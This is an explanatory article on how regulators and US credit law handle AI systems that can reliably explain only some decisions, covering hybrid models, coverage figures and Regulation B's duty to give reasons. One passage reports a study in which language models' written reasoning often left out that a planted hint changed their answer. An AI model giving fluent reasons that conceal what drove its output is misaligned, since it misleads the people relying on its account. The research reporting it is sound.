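# How regulators treat AI systems that can explain only some of their decisions

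## What it means to explain only some decisions

Banks, insurers, hospitals and courts use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the officials who make them. A typical system takes facts about a person, such as income and past debts, and produces a score or a prediction. The organisation then uses that output to make a decision, such as whether to grant a loan. The people affected often want to know the reasons, and in some fields the law entitles them to an explanation. Supervisors also want to know, because a bank that does not understand how its model works may not notice when the model goes wrong.

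Organisations can reliably explain every decision made by some AI systems and almost none made by others, but many systems fall in between. Whether explaining most decisions is good enough depends first on what that means, because the phrase can describe several quite different situations.

### Models people can follow and models they cannot

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives the example of a model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Anyone who has the rules and knows a person's age, sex and number of prior offences can work out the prediction by hand.

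A black box is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, identifies two causes, complexity and secrecy. A deep neural network is too complicated even for its builders to trace. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, seems to be opaque because it is secret. Judging by its documentation, people could follow the model if the company published it. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as the three rules above.

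A post hoc explanation is produced by a second method after a black box has made its decision. One common method, LIME, slightly alters an applicant's data, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. A lender using LIME might then tell an applicant that her short credit history counted most against her. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lists the weaknesses of such methods: the explanation may not match the model's real decision, a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, and there is no agreed measure for checking whether an explanation is correct. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) adds that users typically do not know how accurately the explanation approximates the model or which cases it holds for. An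 organisation acting in bad faith can also manipulate these explanations, which *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) gives as one reason to seek alternatives.

A faithful explanation names what produced the decision, so matching the model's outputs is not enough. Suppose a model predicts arrest from age and criminal record alone. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions using race. It would yield the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", which is false because the first model did not use race.

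Coverage is the share of a system's decisions for which it can give a reliable explanation. The rest are residual decisions. In *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) built a system for reading mammogram results in which three short rules decide 63% of the test cases. A neural network makes the residual decisions, which are the other 37%. Coverage depends on the cases as well as the method. The same technique covered about 12% of cases in a heart dataset and more than 99% in one on reoffending. A lender's coverage could presumably change as its applicants changed, even if its model stayed the same.

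### Three ways to be partly explainable

The mammogram system is a hybrid model, in which an interpretable part decides some cases and passes the rest to a black box (deferral). As a result, only some decisions have explanations. These explanations are strong because everyone who meets the stated condition gets the same outcome. Frost and colleagues contrast this with a common post hoc method, under which a lender might cite a salary of 15,000 as the reason for refusing one applicant, yet approve another who earns 10,000.

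A hybrid model lets the organisation know exactly which decisions lack an explanation. The interpretable part selects the cases to defer, so a person can follow why a case went to the black box, but not why the black box then refused it. Frost and colleagues concede that the design may not suit settings where regulators require explanations for everyone.

Other systems explain every decision, but some of the explanations are unfaithful, and nothing marks which ones. Rudin considers an explanation method that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, and is therefore wrong 10% of the time, and concludes that one can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. That conclusion seems too strong for a developer who wants broad patterns and can tolerate some errors, but it is much harder to reject for an applicant who has only a single letter explaining the decision.

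Language models that write out their reasoning can also be systems that explain only some of their decisions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 such models 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints that pointed to particular answers. When a hint changed the answer, he checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged its influence. It did so 39.7% of the time for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. A keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only about 28.6% of their final answers. The test is artificial, so none of these figures is a coverage rate for loans or medical advice, but they do show that a system can give fluent reasons every time and still leave out what changed its answer.

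Coverage in such systems is difficult to measure because tests of faithfulness give conflicting results. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several of these tests. One keeps only the facts that the explanation names and checks whether the model still supports its decision. Another removes those facts and checks whether the support falls. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

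*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing. Its assets exceed the limit and it also owns a suitable home, either of which bars admission. A language model given the rules and the application cites only the assets to explain the refusal. The explanation passes the first test because the assets alone are enough for a refusal. It fails the second because the family would still be refused without the excess assets, since it owns a home. Whether an organisation can count this decision as explained therefore depends on which test it uses, and so does its coverage figure.

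The more practical problem for the family is that if it brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again. The explanation was true but incomplete. Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven simplified rule systems, drawn from computer access control and benefit eligibility. In six of the seven systems, when several independent grounds for refusal applied, naming a single correct one almost never gave the person a way to reverse the outcome. Among the explanations that stated one real reason in full, 37% left the person refused. The cases were sampled from all possible combinations of facts, so these are not rates for real applicants. Still, a faithful explanation can be of little use to the person who receives it, and a coverage figure does not show how often that happens.

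In the remaining case, the developer can explain a decision and the affected person cannot. Secrecy like that around COMPAS has this effect. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes a method that has a milder form of it. The method is meant to stop competitors from copying a lender's model by sending in many applications and studying the explanations, so it reveals as little of the model as it can. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income under $5,000. The lender might use the method to tell a 19-year-old that he was refused because his income is under $5,000 and he is 20 or younger. The lender does refuse everyone who fits that description, but a competitor learns less from it than from the real rule.

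Zhong and colleagues count this explanation as faithful because the lender could split its rule in two by age without changing any decision. Their logic is valid, but age made no difference to this applicant, and the explanation could reasonably lead her to wait until 21 and try again. Under a stricter definition, a faithful explanation names only what in fact produced the decision, so this one should not mention age. The lender could report coverage of 100% because it understands all of its decisions, even though the applicant only partly understands hers.

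### Two kinds of duty

Legal duties to explain come in two kinds, and the percentage of decisions a system can explain matters differently for each. A duty to give reasons is owed to one person about one decision, usually one that goes against them, such as a refusal of credit or treatment. A duty to understand the system is owed to a supervisor or is a condition of permission to use the system, and it covers the system as a whole.

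Pérez-Cruz and colleagues draw a matching distinction in the technical literature between global explanation, which describes how a model behaves in general, and local explanation, which identifies what drove a particular output. Developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, while a customer asking about a credit decision needs a local one.

The percentage of a model's outputs that a bank can explain can be evidence for a supervisor. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that explainability is a matter of degree, so a supervisor may find that a model is explainable "yes, to a certain extent", with the acceptable extent depending on the use. They would allow exceptions from explainability standards only where the gap is limited and the organisation adds safeguards. Under this approach, the difference between 95% and 60% matters a good deal.

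It is much less obvious why overall coverage should matter to someone with a right to reasons, because she either has a reliable reason or does not, and the reasons the lender gave other people do not help her. However, coverage below 100% need not breach a duty to give reasons. If only refusals call for reasons and every unexplained decision is an approval, everyone who is owed a reason gets one. Frost and colleagues describe a version of their method that explains only unfavourable decisions, but it does not quite achieve this, because the black box still decides the cases that no rule catches and can refuse some of them. Whether a lender meets the duty depends on coverage among the refusals, and overall coverage can be a poor guide to that.

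### How a 90% figure can mislead

A lender might decide 100,000 applications and refuse 20,000 of them. If its system has 90% coverage, 10,000 decisions are residual. If 60% of those are refusals, 6,000 of the 20,000 refused applicants (30%) cannot get the reliable reason they are owed. The lender can still truthfully report that it explains 90% of its decisions.

The result turns on how often the lender refuses the residual cases. With the other numbers unchanged:

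| Refusal rate among residual decisions | Refused applicants with no reliable reason | Share of all refused applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 10% |
| 60% | 6,000 | 30% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

The headline figure describes the refused applicants correctly only in the 20% row, where the lender refuses residual applicants at the same rate as everyone else. This may not be the usual case, because hybrid models keep the easy decisions and defer the difficult ones. If the difficult ones are mostly borderline applicants, the lender would probably refuse closer to half of them than a fifth. The true rate will differ between lenders, and a lender with a hybrid model can count how many residual applicants it refuses. A lender whose explanations are sometimes unfaithful has a harder problem, because it may be able to estimate that 6,000 of its refusal letters are wrong without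 knowing which ones.

### What can happen to the residual decisions

Regulators and courts have several ways of dealing with decisions that nobody can reliably explain. They can combine these approaches, most of which serve one kind of duty better than the other.

- Prohibition. The organisation may not use the system, or may not use it for decisions of this type. Rudin has proposed a narrower ban, on black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well.
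- Transfer to a human. A loan officer decides the 10,000 residual applications. This produces reasons only if the officer forms a view of her own. If she follows the black box's score, she has nothing to put in the letter.
- Validation in place of explanation. The organisation tests whether the system performs as intended, for instance by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, and keeps testing while the system is in use. This can reassure a supervisor, but it gives the 6,000 refused applicants no reasons.
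- Limits on use. The system may handle small loans but not mortgages, say, or must shut off automatically when conditions become unusual.
- Reduced weight. The output may count as one consideration among others but may not settle the decision alone.
- Disclosure for inspection. The organisation opens the model, its code or its test records to a regulator, an independent expert or the affected person. Disclosure can cure secrecy, as it might with COMPAS. It does much less for a neural network that its own builders cannot follow.

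## Models designed to explain a chosen share of decisions

The developer of a hybrid model can decide in advance roughly what share of decisions the model will explain. Researchers have measured how much accuracy these models lose at different shares, and on some credit and reoffending data the loss is small. But two hybrid models that explain similar shares of decisions can leave very different numbers of refused applicants without a reason.

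### How a hybrid model decides

The interpretable part of a hybrid model handles every case first and answers yes, no or "defer". A yes or no is final, and the black box decides the deferred cases.

In *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, Wang (2019) built the interpretable part from a "yes" list and a "no" list of short rules. A case that meets any "yes" rule gets a yes. Of the remaining cases, those that meet any "no" rule get a no, and the rest go to the black box. Wang compares the design to a hospital in which nurses and junior doctors handle textbook symptoms and send irregular cases to experienced doctors. The comparison is imperfect because a patient can ask an experienced doctor to explain the diagnosis, while the black box gives no explanation.

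Later researchers kept the three answers and changed the interpretable part. Wang and Lin's *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) added a version based on a points score with two cut-offs. A lender using it would approve applicants above the upper cut-off, refuse those below the lower one, and leave everyone in between to the black box. Frost and colleagues, who built the mammogram system, used rules that apply in a fixed order and proved guarantees about coverage and accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues used decision trees, in which each answer determines the next question until the case reaches an end point, called a leaf. Each leaf in their trees is labelled yes, no or "defer".

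Ferry and colleagues classify these methods by which part the developer trains first. In all the earlier methods they review, the developer trains the black box first and then fits simple rules around it. Fitting the rules requires only the black box's outputs, so a bank could add rules to a vendor's model without seeing inside it. Ferry and colleagues also tried training the rules first to handle the easy cases, then training the black box with extra weight on the hard ones. Moderate extra weight usually made the black box more accurate on the cases it had to decide.

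The interpretable part gives a sufficient explanation for each case it handles, meaning that the explanation determines the prediction. A lender can check this by confirming that every applicant who fits the explanation got the same outcome.

### Choosing how many decisions to explain

The trade-off is between the error rate, R, and the uncovered share, U. R is the share of all cases that the hybrid gets wrong, counting the mistakes of both parts. U is the share of cases that it defers to the black box, so coverage is 1 − U. Deferring more cases raises U but usually lowers R, because the black box is usually more accurate.

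Schwartz and colleagues give two ways to strike the balance. A developer can put a cap, t, on the uncovered share:

minimise R, subject to U ≤ t

With t = 0.2, this yields the most accurate hybrid that explains at least 80% of the decisions in the training data. Alternatively, the developer can put a price, λ (lambda), on every deferral:

minimise R + λU

The parameter λ sets how much accuracy the developer must gain for each explanation given up. With λ = 0.1, the developer gives up 100 explanations only if using the black box for those decisions avoids more than 10 mistakes.

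Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers and knows which of them repaid. Its decision tree first checks whether a borrower missed a payment in the year before applying. For those who didn't, it checks whether their income was at least $30,000. For those who earned that much, it checks whether they had been in the same job for two years. This sorts the borrowers into four groups, one for each leaf. Without deferral, the tree would approve a group if most of its members repaid and refuse it if most defaulted. The lender then counts the tree's mistakes and the black box's mistakes in each group.

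| Group | People | Tree's decision | Tree's mistakes | Black box's mistakes | Mistakes avoided per 100 deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, higher income | 350 | Approve | 21 | 14 | 2 |
| No missed payment, lower income | 300 | Approve | 96 | 60 | 12 |
| Missed payment, steady job | 200 | Refuse | 80 | 50 | 15 |
| Missed payment, newer job | 150 | Refuse | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The tree alone makes 212 mistakes, an error rate of 21.2%. The black box alone makes 139, or 13.9%.

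If the lender sets a penalty λ for each decision it defers to the black box, it can consider each group separately and defer those where the black box avoids more than λ mistakes per person. With λ = 0.13, it defers only the steady-job group, and the error rate falls to 18.2% with 80% coverage. With λ = 0.10, it also defers the lower-income group, and the error rate falls to 14.6% with 50% coverage. Explaining half of its decisions therefore lowers the lender's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points compared with using the black box for everyone. Explaining the next 30% lowers accuracy by another 3.6 points.

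If the lender caps the share of decisions it defers at t = 0.3, it can defer the 200 people with steady jobs or the 300 with lower incomes, but not both. Deferring the lower-income group is better because it avoids 36 mistakes instead of 30. No fixed penalty per deferral produces this result, because any penalty low enough for the lender to defer the lower-income group also leads it to defer the steady-job group. Schwartz and colleagues construct artificial data in which using a penalty instead of a cap lowers accuracy by almost 25 percentage points. On 13 real datasets the average difference was below 0.3 points, so the choice seems to matter little in practice. A cap is easier to write into a rule because it directly sets the minimum share of decisions that the lender must explain.

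A sufficient explanation can include a reason that made no difference to the decision. Suppose the lender in the example defers only the lower-income group and tells an applicant that it refused her because she missed a payment and has been in her job for less than two years. The explanation is sufficient because the lender refuses everyone who fits it. But the lender also refuses everyone who missed a payment and has been in their job for two years or more, so her time in the job didn't matter. She is in the same position as the 19-year-old whose lender cited his age. The lender could avoid this by merging neighbouring leaves that give the same answer before writing to applicants.

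### Accuracy at different levels of coverage

The published results on credit and reoffending vary a good deal:

| Data | Accuracy of black box alone | Accuracy of hybrid | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default (Wang) | 82% | No loss | 89–91% |
| Reoffending after prison (Wang) | 69–74% | No loss | 65–82% |
| Home-equity credit (Schwartz and colleagues) | 73.0% | 71.7% | 82.4% |
| German loan applicants (Schwartz and colleagues) | 74.7% | 75.7% | 45.7% |
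| Reoffending, Broward County (Ferry and colleagues) | Below the hybrid's | 68.1% | 42.7% |

The ranges in Wang's results come from pairing the rules with three different black boxes. On the credit card data, three or four rules did as well as the black box for about nine customers in ten. Other tasks were much harder, such as predicting which diabetes patients would return to hospital, where the rules could cover only 10% to 26% of patients without losing accuracy.

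In the Broward County model, three rules based on age and prior offences decide 42.7% of the cases, and the hybrid is more accurate than the black box alone. Ferry and colleagues attribute such gains to the rules being simple and so less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. They also argue from theory that, for a given task, the best share of cases for the rules to decide lies somewhere between none and all, but they warn against using their formulas to calculate actual percentages.

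High coverage without a loss of accuracy can also reflect a weak black box. In the German data, 70% of applicants are good risks, so a lender that approved everyone would be right 70% of the time. The black box was right 74.7% of the time, so simple rules had little accuracy to lose. One tree that decided every case without the black box was right 73.7% of the time. The test used only 300 applicants, so each percentage point represents three people.

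Schwartz and colleagues also asked how much effort it takes to build a good hybrid. They compared three algorithms:

- The simplest grows an ordinary tree with standard software, ignoring the black box, and then chooses which leaves to defer, as the lender did above.
- A second takes the black box's accuracy into account while growing the tree.
- A third searches systematically for the best possible tree.

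Averaged over 15 real datasets, the three came within 0.60 percentage points of one another. The more elaborate algorithms did better on some datasets and worse on others, with no consistent advantage. A proof by Schwartz and colleagues helps to explain this. If the black box is about equally accurate for all kinds of cases, the simple method can trail the best possible tree by at most 12.5 points, and by less if the tree is accurate to begin with. The simple method fell clearly behind on artificial data that broke this condition, where the black box was always right for half the cases and no better than chance on the rest. A lender's black box may well be less accurate for some groups of applicants than for others. Most lenders could probably test a hybrid cheaply, so a claim that the black box is indispensable should come with the results of such a test.

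The same team tried the approach on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A neural network first converts each photograph into 112 features that people can recognise, such as a black bill. A decision tree then names the species from those features, or defers to another neural network that works from the pixels. The hybrid gave sufficient explanations for 57% of the images. It was as accurate as a comparison model that used a neural network with about 60,000 parameters in place of the tree. Two kingfishers had the same answers to the tree's first four questions but differed on the fifth, whether the back was grey. The tree identified one as a green kingfisher and deferred the other after two more questions.

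The 57% figure needs a qualification because the network that detects the features is a black box. The explanation starts from the network's finding that the bill is black and cannot show how the network reached it. A lender would have the same problem if a neural network read applicants' bank statements and passed a finding such as "irregular income" to a set of rules. The rules would be easy to follow, but an applicant could not find out why the network classed her income as irregular.

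If a regulator set a minimum coverage, developers would need to meet it reliably. Ferry and colleagues found that the earlier methods were poor at this. Those methods search partly at random, so two runs with identical settings can produce very different coverage. With one method, a developer who wanted at least 50% coverage on the Broward County data would have had to accept about 75% in half of the runs, possibly with lower accuracy. Ferry and colleagues instead treat the minimum as a strict requirement and find the best short list of rules that meets it.

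The limit applies to the training data, so coverage on new cases can be lower. Coverage barely changed in Ferry and colleagues' tests, which used thousands of cases. But in a breast cancer dataset of 286 patients, Schwartz and colleagues built a tree that covered at least 25% of the training patients but only 17.4% of the test patients. A regulator would do better to check coverage on recent decisions than to rely on the figure from development.

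### Which people go without an explanation

In the lending example, the lender can tell an applicant that her application went to the black box because she had missed a payment and had a steady job, but it cannot reliably tell her why the black box refused her.

Wang and Lin suggest applying a post hoc method to the deferred cases. Those explanations would have the usual weaknesses, but the lender would at least know which of its letters relied on them. Ferry and colleagues suggest that a committee of experts could verify the deferred decisions, which takes less work as coverage rises. The committee may catch bad decisions, but its agreement with a decision doesn't show how the model reached it.

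How many refused applicants end up in this position depends on which groups the hybrid defers. Suppose the black box in the lending example refuses 130 of the 200 people in the steady-job group and 100 of the 300 in the lower-income group. The lender's options then look like this:

| Deferred group | Coverage | People refused | Refused with no reliable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, steady job | 80% | 280 | 130 (46%) |
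| No missed payment, lower income | 70% | 450 | 100 (22%) |
| Both | 50% | 380 | 230 (61%) |

Deferring the steady-job group gives higher coverage but leaves 46% of refused applicants without a reason, compared with 22% if the lender defers the lower-income group. A regulator who saw only the coverage column would wrongly conclude that deferring the steady-job group gives a larger share of refused applicants a reason. Deferring the lower-income group does have a drawback for applicants, because the lender refuses 170 more people.

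Both formulas above count a deferred approval and a deferred refusal as the same loss of explanation. They also count a wrongful refusal and a bad loan as equal mistakes, although few lenders or applicants would agree.

In one published example, Wang used a survey of about 4,000 young people to predict which of them would commit offences. The hybrid has a single rule, which predicts no offending for anyone who does not answer yes to three questions about violence and theft among family and friends. That rule covers 78% of the cases without losing accuracy. However, it covers only favourable predictions, so every prediction that a young person will offend comes from the black box. If a court or a school acted on the results, the rule would explain 78% of all decisions but none of the adverse ones.

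Using the same survey, Wang and Lin built a hybrid with one rule that predicts offending and another that predicts none. The rules cover 80% of the cases, and the hybrid is as accurate as the black box it was paired with. The developer could therefore have explained some of the adverse predictions with no apparent loss of accuracy, but doing so earned no extra credit under the formula. The opposite imbalance also occurs. In a hybrid that Wang and Lin built from census data, two rules cover 71.6% of people, and both predict an income below $50,000. If a lender refused everyone with a predicted income below that amount, all the decisions it could explain would be refusals.

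A developer could correct for this by counting toward the cap only those deferred people whom the black box refuses. In the lending example, the lower-income group would then count as 100 people and the steady-job group as 130, and the lender would use those figures to choose between the groups. This seems a small change to the method, and it would match a duty to give reasons much more closely than a cap on all deferrals.

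Hybrids may also defer some kinds of people more often than others, because a rule has to cover enough people to be worth adding. Wang proves that, under her formula, every rule in the best model must cover a minimum share of the training cases. In her experiments, that minimum ranged from 0.1% to 1%, which is 24 to 240 people in the credit card data. Ferry and colleagues considered only rules that applied to at least 1% of cases.

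Such minimums are sensible, because a rule based on a handful of people is unlikely to hold for others. But they make it harder for a small group with unusual finances to get its own rule. Recent immigrants whose credit history is in another country might be sent to the black box more often than other applicants, even if the developer never used nationality. These papers report coverage only for everyone combined, so their figures cannot show how common this is. A lender could find out by calculating coverage for each group, and for the refused applicants in each group.

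### Rudin's proposed mandate

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, organisations should have to show that no equally accurate interpretable model exists before they sell or use a black box. As a weaker alternative, she proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Her main argument is that accuracy and interpretability often do not conflict. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of past debts, complex and simple models usually perform about equally well. In her own work predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.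 In the end, the most accurate models were simple ones. If this is typical, comparing models on a fixed dataset underrates interpretable ones, because it leaves out the correction of data and assumptions, where they help most.

Rudin also doubts that the market will solve the problem. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but it would struggle to make money from three rules that anyone can copy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for interpretable models and releasing them to the public. She accepts that some high-stakes task might need a black box, though she had not found such a task in her work on health, criminal justice, energy and finance. She concedes that a mandate applied too broadly could discourage companies from working in areas where machine learning would help.

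Black boxes are more accurate than interpretable models on some tasks. Wang and Lin compared three black boxes with several interpretable models on four datasets. The largest gap was on a low-stakes task, predicting whether drivers would accept a coupon, where the best black box reached 77.4% and the best interpretable model 67.8%. In predicting whether New York police would frisk someone they had stopped, the scores were 70.2% and 67.9%. There was also a gap on the home-equity data, where the black box scored 73.0% and a tree that decided every case scored 69.6%, a difference of 340 mistakes per 10,000 applicants.

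These results weaken the claim that there is no trade-off, but they do not settle whether high-stakes decisions need black boxes. The results all come from fixed datasets, without the rounds of correction that Rudin describes. In the home-equity test, the tree's inputs showed only whether each number was above or below the median, which discards a lot of information. A careful team might close a gap of two or three points, and a regulator could reasonably expect a large lender to try.

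The harder problem with the mandate is deciding what counts as equal performance. The home-equity lender may keep its black box if the regulator tolerates a one-point loss in performance, but not if it tolerates a four-point loss. A lender that wants to keep its black box also has little reason to build a good interpretable alternative. The reporting duty would help with both problems, because outsiders could judge whether the black box's better performance was worth the loss of explanation and whether the lender had seriously tried to build an interpretable model.

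With hybrid models, a regulator could apply the mandate to only some decisions. Wang found that a few interpretable rules were as accurate as the black box for about 90% of credit card customers. A regulator could require lenders to use such rules for those customers and allow the black box only for the rest. Lenders could also report their accuracy for every share of decisions explained, a curve that Wang and Lin call the efficient frontier. The regulator could then see how much accuracy lenders would lose by explaining the last 10%.

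## Credit refusals in the United States

A lender in the United States must be able to tell each applicant it refuses why it refused them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. Each refused applicant has a separate right to reasons, so a lender that can explain only 90% of its decisions does not meet the duty. The law does not ban black-box models, but a lender that uses one to refuse someone still needs to give an accurate reason.

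### What a refused applicant can ask for

Congress added the duty to explain credit refusals in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, described the duty's purposes in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which it has since withdrawn. According to the circular, lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who learn the reasons can improve their finances or correct the lender if it relied on wrong information.

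The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must say so in writing and either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. She has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. The same duty generally applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. The rules are lighter for loans to larger businesses, and lenders with no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give their reasons orally.

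Lenders don't have to give reasons for approvals, but the lender described earlier, with 90% coverage, could breach the duty to give reasons with each of its 6,000 unexplained refusals. Giving reasons only on request doesn't help much, because the lender can't know in advance which applicants will ask.

The reasons must be specific and must include the principal ones. Regulation B rules out two easy answers: that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, and that she did not reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds some detail:

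- The lender need not give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a principal reason, even one that seems to have little to do with credit, such as the age of the applicant's car.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

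A lender must know which factors contributed most to a refusal, but it does not have to explain the calculation to the applicant or tell her how long she would have needed to live at her address. The reasons it gives can include things she cannot change. A lender may therefore be able to use a model that its developers only partly understand, provided they can reliably identify the main factors.

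Accuracy is the stricter requirement. The letter to the 19-year-old in the earlier example would probably violate Regulation B because it cited his age as well as his income, and the lender did not consider age. It would also suggest that the lender had used a characteristic that the Act protects.

### How a lender picks the principal reasons

A traditional credit scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average among applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average among all applicants.

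Suppose the pass mark is 150 and an applicant scores 100:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 35 | 55 | 20 | 57 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 28 | 8 | 50 | 30 |
| Current debts | 30 | 45 | 15 | 46 | 16 |
| Time at address | 15 | 24 | 9 | 27 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 152 | 52 | 180 | 80 |

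If the lender gives two reasons, they are missed payments and current debts under the first method, and length of credit history and missed payments under the second. Length of credit history ranks last under the first method because, in this example, applicants who are only just approved also tend to have short histories.

The commentary accepts both methods. So even with a model that anyone can follow, two lenders could send the same applicant accurate letters, one leading her to pay down her debts and the other to wait. Listing all four factors would remove the conflict but tell her less about which ones matter.

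Black-box models add a further difficulty because they don't assign a fixed number of points to each factor, and the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 15%. Its model predicts 5% for a typical applicant, 7% for one who differs only in having high debts, 6% for one who differs only in having a short credit history, and 25% for one who has both.

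An applicant with both is 20 percentage points above the typical applicant. If the lender adds the debts first, they account for 2 of those points and the credit history for 18. If it adds the credit history first, the history accounts for 1 point and the debts for 19. A common post hoc method, which uses Shapley values from game theory, averages the two orders and assigns 10.5 points to the debts and 9.5 to the credit history. This is a reasonable way to divide the total, but the model itself contains no such division. The lender would have approved the applicant if either factor had been typical.

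The commentary also allows any other method that gives results "substantially similar" to one of the two scorecard methods. A lender cannot make that comparison directly if its model does not assign points to each factor, and the commentary has no instructions for that case.

### Which part of a hybrid model must supply the reasons

No rule in the commentary deals with hybrid models. The nearest one covers lenders that combine a credit score with the judgement of a loan officer. Such a lender also has two stages, so the rule offers a guide to how Regulation B might treat a hybrid:

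| What happens under the existing rule | Where the reasons must come from | Nearest case in a hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| The score leads to a refusal | The factors in the score | An interpretable rule refuses the applicant |
| The applicant passes the score, but the officer refuses her | The factors the officer reviewed | None, because a "yes" from the interpretable part is final |
| The score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal, and the officer refuses her | Both stages | The interpretable part defers, and the black box refuses her |

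If a lender automatically refuses everyone who has declared bankruptcy, it tells the applicant that the bankruptcy was the reason. A separate provision in the commentary requires lenders to disclose the specific factor behind such automatic refusals.

The third row covers residual decisions. In the earlier lending example, the decision tree deferred people who had missed a payment but had a steady job, and the black box refused 130 of them. If the grey-band rule applies, the lender must tell these people the main factors that led the black box to refuse them, as well as the missed payment. The lender would still have to explain the black box's refusal if deferral were treated as merely passing the application along, rather than as a stage of the decision, because all the reasons would then have to come from the black box.

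The lender might use the black box only to approve people its tree had refused. The tree would refuse everyone who had missed a payment, and the black box could then approve some of the 200 with steady jobs. If it approved 70, the lender could truthfully tell the other 130 that they had missed a payment. But the 70 had also missed one, so the missed payment does not explain why the black box approved one group and not the other. The grey-band rule suggests that the lender would have to give the factors that separated them.

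If the lender instead passes deferred cases to a loan officer who reviews them afresh, the reasons for a refusal can be the factors the officer reviewed, plus any from the interpretable part. But if a black box first scores the application and places it in a grey band, the reasons must also come from that score, so the lender still has to explain the black box even though a person makes the final decision.

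A hybrid can also hide a second ground for refusal. In some hybrids, the rules run in a fixed order and the first match decides the case. Suppose the first rule refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy and the second refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income. An applicant who meets both conditions receives a letter citing only the bankruptcy. The lender never considered her debts, so Regulation B does not seem to require the letter to mention them. She could wait years for the bankruptcy to stop counting, reapply and be refused again because of her debts. The family in Arunkumar V's housing example had the same problem. A scorecard protects applicants better here, because the lender scores every factor and cannot omit a principal one from the letter.

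### Credit scores from other companies

Many lenders rely partly on a credit score calculated by another company. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders that use such a score when refusing credit to tell the applicant the score and the key factors that lowered it. The lender normally lists up to four factors, in order of importance, and may add a fifth if the number of recent credit inquiries was also a key factor. The Act also applies to landlords, employers and insurers who use consumer reports.

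These factors explain the score, which may be only one part of the lender's decision. Under the commentary, a lender therefore cannot give them in place of the reasons required by Regulation B. If a lender refuses someone because her credit report shows overdue debts, it must tell her about the overdue debts. The lender cannot just say that it obtained a report or list the factors behind her score.

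Lenders now use other records too. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* covered a warning by Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. The rights of an applicant refused over her rental history depend on where the lender got the record. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, so she knows where to complain about errors.

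Regulation B would require the lender to name rental history if it was a principal reason for the refusal, regardless of where the record came from. But even an accurate reason would not tell the applicant whether rental history was a proxy for race. Discrimination usually shows up only when someone compares many applicants.

### The two circulars on AI

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars, which are guidance for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, it concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit even when they use complex algorithms. A lender may not use an algorithm so complex that it cannot identify those reasons, and the CFPB did not accept a lender's failure to understand its own methods as a defence.

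The CFPB did not rule out post hoc explanations, but it said in an endnote that they only approximate a model. Lenders would have to check the accuracy of the approximation, which might be impossible for some black-box models. The circular thus required lenders to either find a reliable reason for an unexplained refusal or stop using the model to refuse that applicant.

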